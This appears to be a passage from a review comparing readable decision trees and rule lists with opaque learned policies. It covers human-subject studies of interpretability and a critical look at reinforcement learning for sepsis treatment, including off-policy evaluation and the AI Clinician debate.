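The sepsis policy is provably optimal in the model, but nobody can read it. Anyone can follow START, the triage tree for disasters, but no program can prove that it sorts injured people correctly, because there is no exact model of them to check it against. An authority's choice between a proven policy and a readable one depends largely on how far it trusts the model behind the proof.

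In the drone example, the repaired tree is safe only if gusts move the drone by no more than 1 metre. A gust that moves it 1.5 metres could take it from 34 metres down to 29.5. An altimeter that reads a metre too high would have a similar effect. The sepsis model is a rougher approximation. It groups real patients into 716 clinical states, and its probabilities come from treatment between 2001 and 2012. It carries a warning against using it to guide medical practice.

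Choosing which property to verify matters as much. A drone can satisfy its height limit while hovering at 40 metres, then fall when its battery runs out. A verification program will check the battery only if someone includes it in the property.

An operator who relies on a proof also has to recognise when its assumptions no longer hold. If ice blocks a sensor, the measurements may place the aircraft in the wrong box, and nothing in the proof would reveal the error. Designers can add a monitor that checks the assumptions in flight and alerts the operator when one fails.

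## Whether people can follow and check these policies

Proofs and simulated returns describe what a policy does when a computer runs it, but an operator may have to predict what the policy will do, carry it out by hand, or notice when it is wrong. Experiments show fairly clearly that readable models help people predict a policy's actions. There is less evidence that they help people notice mistakes, and some evidence that they make mistakes harder to notice.

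### Predicting the next action

Silva and colleagues gave 15 people three policies for cart-pole: a decision tree, a rule list and a simplified neural network. For each policy, the participants worked out the action in five states and then rated how understandable and usable the policy was. They rated the tree and the rule list higher than the network and finished sooner with them. Both differences were statistically significant.

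The study reports ratings and times but not how many answers were correct, so a participant who rushed through the tree and got the wrong answer would have counted in the tree's favour. The researchers had also limited the network's weights to two possible values to make it easier for participants to work through. Participants who saw the full version afterwards said they would have given up on it. Yet that network had no hidden layer, so it did little more than add up weighted measurements. The arithmetic probably put people off, and it would also be a problem with many readable formulas.

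*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) reports a study in which 34 participants calculated a car's acceleration and lane change from a decision tree, from the same tree written as a paragraph, and from a neural network. They were more accurate and much faster with the tree than with the network. The paragraph worked about as well as the tree, so readers who dislike diagrams can use text instead. Participants did not improve with practice; they were fastest and most accurate on their first attempt, perhaps because they got tired or because later questions involved more traffic.

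In a simulated motorway driving task, one of these trees, with four leaves, earned slightly more reward than the best network and made no unsafe lane changes in ten episodes. Another four-leaf tree, with simpler formulas in its leaves, made 30 unsafe lane changes.

In both studies, people could look at the policy and had no other task. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) instead had 48 people watch recordings of a person and a program building a house together in the video game Minecraft. The recordings stopped every two minutes for questions. Some came with no explanation, some with a short phrase about what the program was doing, and some with the program's decision tree, with the active path highlighted. Both kinds of explanation helped people understand how the program made decisions, but only the tree significantly improved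 their predictions of what it would do next. The researchers had designed these trees by hand, with only four leaves each.

### Working alongside a readable policy

Being able to predict a teammate did not reliably make people work faster. In a second experiment by Paleja and colleagues, 30 people built the house themselves while the program fetched and made materials. Each person played three times with the same program but a different explanation each time. The 13 slower players finished sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation, but the tree did not speed them up. The 17 faster players took longer with an explanation, and longer still when the screen showed two trees instead of one. They may already have understood the program well enough that reading about it only distracted them.

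The researchers divided the players into slow and fast after looking at their building times, so these results are tentative. But participants rated the program as more intelligent and a better teammate when they could see its tree. High ratings can therefore accompany unchanged or worse performance, and such ratings were half of the evidence in the cart-pole study.

Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, let people change the policy as well as read it. Fifty people made soup with a program in a version of the video game Overcooked, playing four rounds in each of two kitchens. One group could see the program's decision tree between rounds, and another played with a program that used the same tree but never saw it. Seeing the tree brought no measurable benefit. A third group could edit the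 tree, and in one kitchen they scored higher than those who could only look at it. People who already knew about decision trees improved more in that kitchen.

A neural network was generally the better partner, although its lead over the editable tree was not significant in the kitchen where editing helped. This comparison is weak evidence about readability because the network was a stronger player. In simulation, it scored 403 and 295 in the two kitchens, while the trees scored 315 and 171. The comparison between the visible and the hidden tree is fairer, but with ten people in each group, the study could have detected only a large effect. The trees also had just two and three leaves, so people may have worked out the policy by playing with it.

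### AI-Interpret and its flowcharts

An operator who has to carry out a policy needs to do more than predict it. *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2021) tested whether people make better decisions when they follow a flowchart derived from a policy.

The task is an artificial planning game in which a monkey climbs a tree by one of six routes, each with three steps. The tree contains 12 hidden rewards, some negative. The player can reveal any reward for $1 before choosing a route. The policy determines which reward to reveal next and when to stop. Even this small game has over 16 million possible states of knowledge, too many to list in a table that a person could use.

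The researchers' program, AI-Interpret, turns such a policy into a short logical formula:

```
record 64 runs of the policy
describe each choice using a list of 14,206 logical statements
group similar choices together
repeat:
    look for short formulas that fit the remaining groups
    test them by playing many new rounds
    if any earns about 70% of the policy's return:
        return the simplest of the good ones
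    otherwise drop the group that is hardest to describe
```

Unlike VIPER, AI-Interpret can ignore behaviour that has no simple description, provided the remaining rule still yields enough reward. It needs only examples of a policy's choices, so researchers could also apply it to a neural network. In these experiments, however, the policies came from an exact calculation. The researchers translated the formulas into questions by hand and improved the wording after testing it on people.

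In one version of the game, the rewards on the last step are the largest, at −48, −24, 24 or 48. The player considers a hidden reward and asks roughly these questions:

```
was the last reward revealed a 48?             yes -> don't click
is this one on the highest level still hidden? no  -> don't click

yes -> click
```

The rule works because the last step has six rewards, and the chance that at least one is 48 is 1 − 0.75⁶, or 82%. Once the player has found a 48, further searching is rarely worth the fee.

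### Return on paper and in people's hands

Skirzyński and colleagues ran a separate experiment for each of three versions of the game, with 119 to 157 online workers in each analysis. These are the average scores per round:

| Largest rewards | Best policy | Flowchart, followed exactly | People with the flowchart | People without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the last step | 39.97 | 39.17 | 34.47 | 28.41 |
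| On the first step | 30.14 | 28.47 | 24.02 | 22.75 |
| Same on every step | 9.33 | 7.03 | 5.95 | 4.17 |

The flowchart raised scores significantly in the first and third versions. In the second, most people already looked at the nearest rewards first, which is the right strategy there.

The table also separates two kinds of loss. In the first version, replacing the best policy with a flowchart reduced performance by 0.8 points, and people's departures from the flowchart reduced it by another 4.7. In the second, the losses were 1.7 and 4.5. Comparing the policies in simulation would have measured only the first, smaller loss in each version.

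In the third version, people lost only 1.1 points by departing from the rule, although the rule was harder. But these participants had much more training and answered the flowchart's questions one at a time on the screen. The researchers also excluded 30 of the 149 recruits for needing at least four attempts to pass a quiz. An airline or hospital could train its staff this way, but it could not exclude a fifth of them so easily.

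Participants with flowcharts earned a bonus for following them, but many still didn't follow them. In the first version, only 48% made choices that agreed with the flowchart more than 80% of the time, and in the third, only 25% did. Airline crews also depart from their checklists, but these participants were doing a quiet task with the flowchart in front of them.

A fourth experiment compared flowcharts with feedback after each round. The median score was 20.1 with a flowchart and 14.3 with feedback. The feedback told people only whether their first move had been right and which move would have been better, so the result is weak evidence that a flowchart beats a good instructor.

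### From flowcharts to written instructions

These flowcharts are tedious because the player has to think of a possible click and then check whether the rule allows it. *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids* (Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues, 2022) presents a second program that produces a list of steps instead. The program searches the recorded runs for the order in which the policy uses the parts of the formula, and looks for a condition that marks each change from one part to the next. It then removes statements that do not help explain the runs and puts the rest into sentence templates such as "repeat this step until".

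To find out whether steps are easier to follow than a flowchart, the researchers first gave 21 people steps written by hand and another 21 a flowchart. People using the steps made choices that matched the intended rule 85% of the time and finished in 21 seconds, compared with 69% and 32 seconds for those using the flowchart. So the form of a procedure can matter a good deal even when the underlying rule is the same.

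The researchers then tested the generated instructions on two more realistic problems, with 109 people in the analysis. In one, people chose among three mortgages after revealing up to three interest rates. The instructions were to look at the long-term rates first. People who received them picked the cheapest mortgage in 81% of trials, compared with 47% for people without instructions. In the other, people planned a road trip by looking up hotel prices, and the instructions raised the average score from 237 to 276. Participants were free to ignore the advice, and in the road trip problem only about half of their choices agreed with it.

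Both problems suited the method because most of the cost came at the end, where people tend not to look, and a two-sentence rule was enough to correct this habit. A doctor adjusting several drugs may need a much longer rule, and may have to apply it while the patient's condition is changing.

### Human error and the length of a tree

The chance of a mistake grows with the number of tests an operator must answer in a decision tree, as it does with the number of items on a checklist. If the operator answers each test correctly with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of getting all d tests right is pᵈ. At p = 0.98, this is 90% for five tests and 82% for ten.

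A longer tree can therefore have a higher return on paper and do worse in use. Suppose that an invented tree with five tests earns 90 when a computer runs it, one with ten tests earns 95, and a decision with any mistake along the way earns 20. The expected result is

pᵈ × (return on paper) + (1 − pᵈ) × 20

which is 83.3 for the shorter tree and 81.3 for the longer one. The longer tree is better only if operators get each test right more than about 98.6% of the time.

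People may reach the wrong action less often with real trees, because two neighbouring leaves may state the same action, a later decision may correct an earlier one, and many cases need only a few tests, as with START. But mistakes are often not independent, since one misread instrument can cause errors in several tests. Running time and program size, the usual stand-ins for readability, do not measure these effects. To choose between two trees, a designer would have to measure how often trained operators make mistakes with each one under working conditions.

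### Noticing when the model is wrong

Supporters of readable models expect people to catch a model's errors more easily when they can see how it works.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran a series of randomised experiments with 3,800 participants. The models participants saw behaved identically but differed in how many features they used and whether their workings were visible. As expected, participants were best at predicting a model's output when its workings were visible and it used few features. But they were no better at following such a model's advice when doing so would have helped them. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes.

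The researchers suspect information overload. A person busy working through a calculation may not stop to ask whether the answer makes sense. The participants were not professionals using a familiar model, so experts might do better. Even so, the result seriously weakens the argument that people who can follow each step can also check the outcome.

Professionals also miss a model's mistakes. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose written cases of acute respiratory failure. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they got advice from a model that was deliberately biased, for example to treat old age as a sign of pneumonia. When the advice came with an explanation, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

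Those explanations were post-hoc heat maps laid over chest X-rays to explain an opaque model. A decision tree with the same bias would contain a visible test for age, which is much easier to object to. But someone has to read that test critically, and experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people often don't when they have a case to decide.

Training people to use AI may not be enough either. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included judging a chatbot's answers critically. Doctors who received chatbot advice with deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those who received correct advice. The advice was in ordinary prose that the doctors could read easily.

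The best examples of people finding errors by reading a model come from a different situation, in which specialists examined a whole model with no case waiting for a decision. The doctors who objected to the asthma rule and the researchers who saw that their tree never looked for its goal also knew what a sensible rule would look like. These are single successes, and nobody knows how many flaws other readers have missed. A fair test would plant errors in both trees and networks, give trained reviewers the same time and testing tools for each, and count the errors they find.

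## Choosing treatments in intensive care

Researchers can compare a decision tree with a neural network in a simulator by running both for 100 episodes. But nobody has an accurate simulator of a patient with sepsis, and letting an untested policy choose the doses could kill people. Researchers therefore use hospital records both to learn treatment policies and to estimate how well those policies would work. The records contain the outcome of the treatment each patient received, but not of any other treatment. Point scores for single predictions avoid this problem, because a record includes whether the predicted event happened.

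### How the AI Clinician learned from hospital records

A doctor treating sepsis has to decide repeatedly how much fluid to give through a drip and how much of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Too little treatment can starve the organs of blood, too much fluid can damage them, and doctors disagree about the best balance. In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, presented a policy for these decisions, which they built as follows:

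1. They took 17,083 intensive care admissions from a Boston teaching hospital and divided each record into four-hour periods, covering up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis. Each period has 48 variables, such as blood pressure and age.
2. A clustering program sorted the periods into 750 groups with similar values. Each group is one state.
3. They divided the doses of fluid and vasopressor into five levels each, including none, which gives 25 possible actions.
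4. They counted how often each action led from one state to another and turned the counts into probabilities, leaving out transitions seen fewer than five times.
5. They set the reward at +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.
6. A standard algorithm, policy iteration, calculated the value of every state under the current policy, switched each state to its best action, and repeated this until nothing changed.

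The researchers built 500 versions of the AI Clinician from different samples of the records and chose the one with the highest cautious estimate of its return. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals, where the estimated return was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. The policy generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. It would have had patients on vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% in the records.

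The AI Clinician's policy is a table with one dose combination for each of the 750 states, and the system contains no neural network. But the table is hardly readable, because to find a patient's row by hand, a doctor would have to compare about 48 numbers with the centres of 750 clusters, which takes some 36,000 subtractions. The AI Clinician's results are therefore not evidence for either deep reinforcement learning or procedures that operators can follow.

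### What deep networks changed

Clustering treats all patients in a group as identical, even if one is much closer to collapse. Some of the same researchers had already tried to avoid this in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) by giving a deep network each patient's measurements directly.

A network can also give a confident value to a treatment that doctors almost never used, because no records contradict it. Later methods discourage this. For example, *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) used conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the data. It also replaced the usual reward with one based on discharge summaries. A language model read the summaries and scored each patient's course from 1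 (rapid death) to 5 (good recovery), and a second network learned a reward from these scores. The resulting policies were associated with faster recovery from shock and more days without organ support, but mortality was similar to that under rewards based on outcomes alone.

Other deep policies stay close to what doctors do. The policy in *Empowering Clinicians with Medical Decision Transformers* (2024) mostly imitates them but gives less fluid on average. Over 91% of the patients in its data survived, so training did little to move the network away from ordinary practice.

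In *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment*, Kumar, Saran and colleagues (2026) call their deep system interpretable because a language model writes a rationale for each recommendation. The language model receives the action after the other models have chosen it, so the rationale is a post-hoc explanation. Two other models can also override the reinforcement learning policy when their confidence is high enough, so the policy may not have chosen the recommended action.

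### Estimating a return from other doctors' decisions

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from records of decisions made under another policy. The usual method is importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen. A patient's weight w is the product, over all decisions, of

(probability that the new policy takes the recorded action) / (probability that the doctors take it)

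Weighted importance sampling then estimates the new policy's return as

Σ wR / Σ w

where R is each patient's return. Suppose a new policy gives a drug at both of two decisions, and there are six invented patients:

| Patient | Doctors' chance of giving the drug | Drug given | Weight | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, then 0.2 | Both times | 10 | +100 |
| B | 0.5, then 0.5 | Both times | 4 | −100 |
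| C | 1, then 0.5 | Both times | 2 | +100 |
| D, E and F | Various | Once or never | 0 | Ignored |

Patient A's weight is 1/0.5 × 1/0.2 = 10. The weight is large because few patients like A received the drug twice, so A has to represent those who didn't. The estimate is (1,000 − 400 + 200) / 16 = 50. The unweighted version divides by the number of patients instead, which gives 800 / 6 = 133, although no policy can earn more than 100. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the estimate within the possible range but makes it somewhat biased in small samples.

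If patient A had died, the estimate would have been −75 instead of 50. A common measure of this fragility is the effective sample size,

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

which is 256 / 120, or about 2.1, in the example. The estimate is about as reliable as one from two equally weighted patients.

### How few patients remain

The problem grows with the number of decisions. If the doctors and the new policy have a 70% chance of agreeing on each decision, independently of the other decisions, they agree on all 13 decisions of an average stay for only about 1% of patients (0.7¹³).

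Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, measured this on records from the same Boston database, with 750 clusters and 25 actions. Komorowski and two other AI Clinician authors also worked on the paper. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had been treated exactly as the learned policy recommended. These patients were also atypical, with stays averaging 3.7 periods instead of 13. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

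In one test, never giving either drug appeared to be the best policy. The only patients whose care matched that policy were those doctors left untreated, mostly because they were less ill. Their high survival rate then counted as evidence for withholding treatment from everyone.

The AI Clinician's evaluation avoided weights of zero by treating the policy as if it followed its recommendation only 99% of the time. This makes little practical difference, because if the remaining 1% is shared equally among the other 24 actions, a single disagreement still cuts a patient's weight by a factor of about 2,400.

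The AI Clinician's estimated return of 84.5 is also doubtful. With a reward of 100 for survival and −100 for death, that return means that about 8% of patients die, or fewer once discounting is included, compared with the 16.4% who died in the test hospitals. The policy would therefore have had to cut deaths by about half, although Komorowski and colleagues note that attempts to find new treatments for sepsis had failed for 10 to 15 years.

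Estimating the return inside a model built from the records does not solve the problem. Gottesman and colleagues got an estimate of about 70 this way, although a policy that kept every patient alive would score only about 50 at the usual length of stay. For the same reason, COOL-MC's proof of optimal survival for its sepsis policy is weak evidence about real patients.

Komorowski and colleagues also argued that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, while most recommended doses are small compared with the largest ones. A large difference between the actual and recommended doses is therefore mainly a sign that the patient was very sick.

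The states also depended on the details of the clustering, so a doctor could hardly treat the policy's recommendations as discoveries about sepsis. When Gottesman and colleagues repeated the clustering with 100 groups from a different random start, the new policy recommended the same treatment as the original only 26% of the time.

### Jeter's criticisms and the reply

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, built their own version because the original code was not yet available to them. They used data from 5,366 patients who had received both drugs, and shortened the time periods to one hour. For one patient, their version recommended no treatment for hours while blood pressure was below the usual target of 65. They suspected that the evaluation method rewards this behaviour, because when a policy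 departs from the doctors' treatment of very sick patients, those patients receive almost no weight and their deaths barely lower the policy's score.

They also objected to the four-hour periods. A patient's blood pressure may collapse, and a vasopressor may restore it, within a single period. The average for that period could then look normal, and the program would learn that doctors give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure.

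Komorowski and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They pointed out that Jeter's version used a different model and a small part of the data, and that one patient's record proves little about either model. They accepted that four-hour time steps were coarse, but defended using survival as the only reward because trials had found that improving short-term measurements such as blood pressure does not necessarily save lives.

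They agreed that the high estimate for the policy of giving no drugs comes from healthy patients, but argued that the AI Clinician could not be benefiting from the same bias because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors do. This shows that the AI Clinician isn't simply avoiding treatment, but not that the few patients who carry most of the weight in its estimate are typical, as the estimate requires.

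They also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action, so the policy seldom suggests something doctors never do. But if 5% of patients receive the recommended dose at each decision, only 1 in 400 receives it twice in a row. In another check, the model predicted 22.47% mortality under the doctors' own treatment, against 22.5% in the data. This suggests that the model describes ordinary care well, but the dispute is about what happens when treatment changes.

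The two sides disagreed least about interpretability. In their 2018 paper, Komorowski and colleagues had called the recommendations clinically interpretable because a separate model showed that the recommendations depended on sensible measurements. Jeter and colleagues objected that this does not explain any individual dose. Komorowski and colleagues agreed, and also wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

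### Decision lists for treatment

Statisticians have developed readable alternatives, which they call treatment regimes. In *Interpretable Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2018), Yichi Zhang and colleagues learn a separate decision list (another name for a rule list) for each stage of treatment. The method starts with the last stage, where it estimates how each patient would fare under each possible treatment and finds the short decision list that gives the best average outcome. It then repeats this for the previous stage, on the assumption that doctors will follow the list already found. Zhang and colleagues applied the method to a trial of staged treatment for bipolar disorder.

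In *Learning Cost-Effective and Interpretable Treatment Regimes* (2017), Himabindu Lakkaraju and Cynthia Rudin presented a program that searches for an ordered list of rules that leads to good outcomes while keeping down the cost of tests and treatments. The order matters because a patient who matches an early rule never needs the tests mentioned in later ones. They tried the program on records of asthma patients and of judges' bail decisions. It makes only one decision per person, so the method would need extending before it could adjust a drug every few hours.

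Doctors could spot an absurd recommendation in a decision list, as they did with the asthma rule. But if the list is learned from ordinary hospital records, its estimated benefit depends on the same assumptions as a neural network's.

### Building a policy from what doctors usually do

Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, start from the problem of evaluating a treatment policy. They train decision trees to predict what doctors do, then recommend the most common treatment in each leaf. The resulting policy is readable if the trees are small, and it is close enough to existing practice that many patient records match it, which helps with evaluation. Because patients often stay on the same treatment, one tree predicts whether the doctor will change it and another predicts the new treatment. A third tree predicts the first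 treatment.

A looser version of the policy allows the two or three most common treatments in each leaf and chooses among them in the same proportions as doctors. Another version picks whichever of these had the best average outcome.

The team tested the policies on 1,565 patients with rheumatoid arthritis and 11,482 with sepsis, splitting the data 50 times. For arthritis, the reward is 10 minus a score of disease activity, so higher is better. For sepsis, it is again 100 for survival and −100 for death:

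| Policy | Arthritis: estimated return | Effective patients | Sepsis: estimated return | Effective patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' actual treatment | −1.1 | 779 | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Tree, most common treatment | 0.7 | 406 | 74.1 | 64 |
| Tree, three most common | −0.5 | 639 | 75.1 | 629 |
| Tree, best outcome of the three | 3.2 | 17 | 85.3 | 7 |
| Q-learning on clusters | 0.0 | 3 | 86.0 | 14 |
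| Deep Q-network | 0.0 | 5 | 89.3 | 2 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | −1.8 | 7 | 83.0 | 19 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −0.9 | 6 | 67.3 | 6 |
| Random treatment | 1.7 | 1 | 97.9 | 2 |

The estimated returns for sepsis do not show whether the deep policies are better or worse than the trees. Choosing treatments at random has the highest estimated return and appears to reduce mortality to about 1%, but this estimate has an effective sample size of about two patients. The deep Q-network's estimated return of 89.3 is no more trustworthy, because its effective sample size is also about two.

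The estimates for the simpler trees have much more support. In arthritis, always choosing the most common treatment was associated with disease activity 1.8 points lower than under actual care. In sepsis, the version with three common treatments has an estimated return of 75.1, or about 12.5% of patients dying instead of 14.2%. That would be a worthwhile improvement if it were real, but patients who receive the usual treatment may be more straightforward cases, and matching more records does not remove this bias.

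The trees predicted doctors' choices slightly less accurately than a recurrent neural network for sepsis (86.8 against 88.1) and more accurately for arthritis (94.9 against 91.8). On this scale, 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. But a policy that follows the majority can at best make care more consistent. It cannot discover treatments that most doctors have overlooked, and the possibility of discovering them is the main attraction of reinforcement learning.

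### OVISS and the timing of vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) examines a narrower decision, when doctors should add vasopressin for patients in septic shock. These patients, whose blood pressure stays dangerously low, usually receive another vasopressor, norepinephrine, first. According to a summary of the same title by the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine (ESICM, 2025), the researchers trained a model on 3,608 patients in California and evaluated it on 10,845 others.

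The learned rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. Lesnick reports that the rule would also have started the drug earlier, at a median of 4 hours after the onset of shock rather than 5, and at a lower norepinephrine dose, 0.20 rather than 0.37 micrograms per kilogram per minute. When doctors' timing was similar to the rule's, the odds of dying in hospital were 0.81 times as high as when it differed (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). If 30% of patients died when the timing differed, this ratio would mean that about 26% died when it was similar.

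No doctor in the study was following the rule, so the ratio compares patients whose care happened to match it with those whose care did not. A team that starts vasopressin promptly may also be quick to give the right antibiotic. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, point out that the data did not include antibiotics, bacterial cultures or whether doctors had controlled the source of infection.

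They also cite the study's E-value of 1.46, which measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the whole result. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Because death is common in septic shock, the risk ratio is usually approximated by the square root of the odds ratio. Inverting the odds ratio of 0.81 so that it exceeds 1 gives a risk ratio of √(1/0.81) = 1.11 and an E-value of 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) = 1.46. A hidden factor that made both well-timed vasopressin and survival 1.46 times as likely could therefore explain the entire association. The same calculation for the end of the confidence interval closer to 1 gives about 1.27, and prompt antibiotics could plausibly have an effect of that size.

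The reward also raises doubt, because the model lost 20 points for a death and gained 1 for each reduction in the norepinephrine dose, so a long series of reductions could outweigh a death. Earlier randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs also found much less benefit. When the trials were pooled, patients given these drugs had 0.95 times the risk of death of other patients, and the confidence interval included no effect.

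How the learned model compares with readable procedures depends mostly on which procedures the study tested it against. The researchers used simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when norepinephrine exceeds 0.7. Murray and colleagues consider these rules unrealistically late and suggest starting it at 0.25, or six hours after the onset of shock. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* gives 0.25 to 0.50 as the range in current guidelines. A nurse could apply such a rule by reading one number off the pump, but nobody knows whether the learned model would beat it.

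### Evidence from trials up to late 2026

A randomised trial can test the general idea of earlier vasopressin without using the model. The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* describes 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho that alternate between two readable rules, starting vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches either 0.1 or 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days. On 19 November 2026, Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* reported that earlier use of vasopressin does not lower mortality in septic shock. This makes OVISS's estimated benefit less believable, because OVISS mostly recommended giving vasopressin earlier and to more people, but it does not refute a rule that picks the moment for each patient.

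Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested how doctors use a system partly based on deep learning. A neural network finds similar past patients, and the program recommends the treatment with the lowest estimated mortality among them. On 6,928 recorded patients, the system scored higher than the doctors under weighted importance sampling. This advantage disappeared in complex cases, such as those with abnormal results in several organ systems, where advice would be most useful.

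The team then gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six complex written cases. A panel of five experts had rated every possible treatment in advance. Physicians chose a treatment with the best rating in 47% of cases without help and in 56% with the system's recommendation, a difference that could be due to chance. If they had always followed the recommendation, the figure would have been 32%. They often improved on poor advice by choosing a dose next to the recommended one. A policy with a favourable estimate from records can therefore give worse advice than doctors' own judgement in difficult cases, and studying the policy alone will not show how doctors will use it.

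Research on ventilator settings also relies on observational evidence. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) discusses a reinforcement learning system that recommends these settings. Patients whose care resembled its recommendations had 3.1 to 5.0 more ventilator-free days, but nobody had assigned patients to receive the recommended care. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026), a review of sepsis care, describes most of the evidence for learned fluid strategies as retrospective and calls for prospective studies.

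Researchers have tested deep reinforcement learning on patients in at least one setting less urgent than intensive care. In 2023, Guangyu Wang and colleagues used it to recommend insulin doses for 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, whose average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre. The feasibility trial did not compare the system with a readable dosing rule.

None of these studies assigned some patients to a deep policy and others to a readable one, so they do not show that either saves more lives. Such a trial would be expensive in sepsis because it would need about 7,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 25% to 23%. A hospital that prefers a readable treatment rule gives up no advantage that deep reinforcement learning has been shown to have in sepsis, but it still needs a trial to find out whether its own rule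 works.
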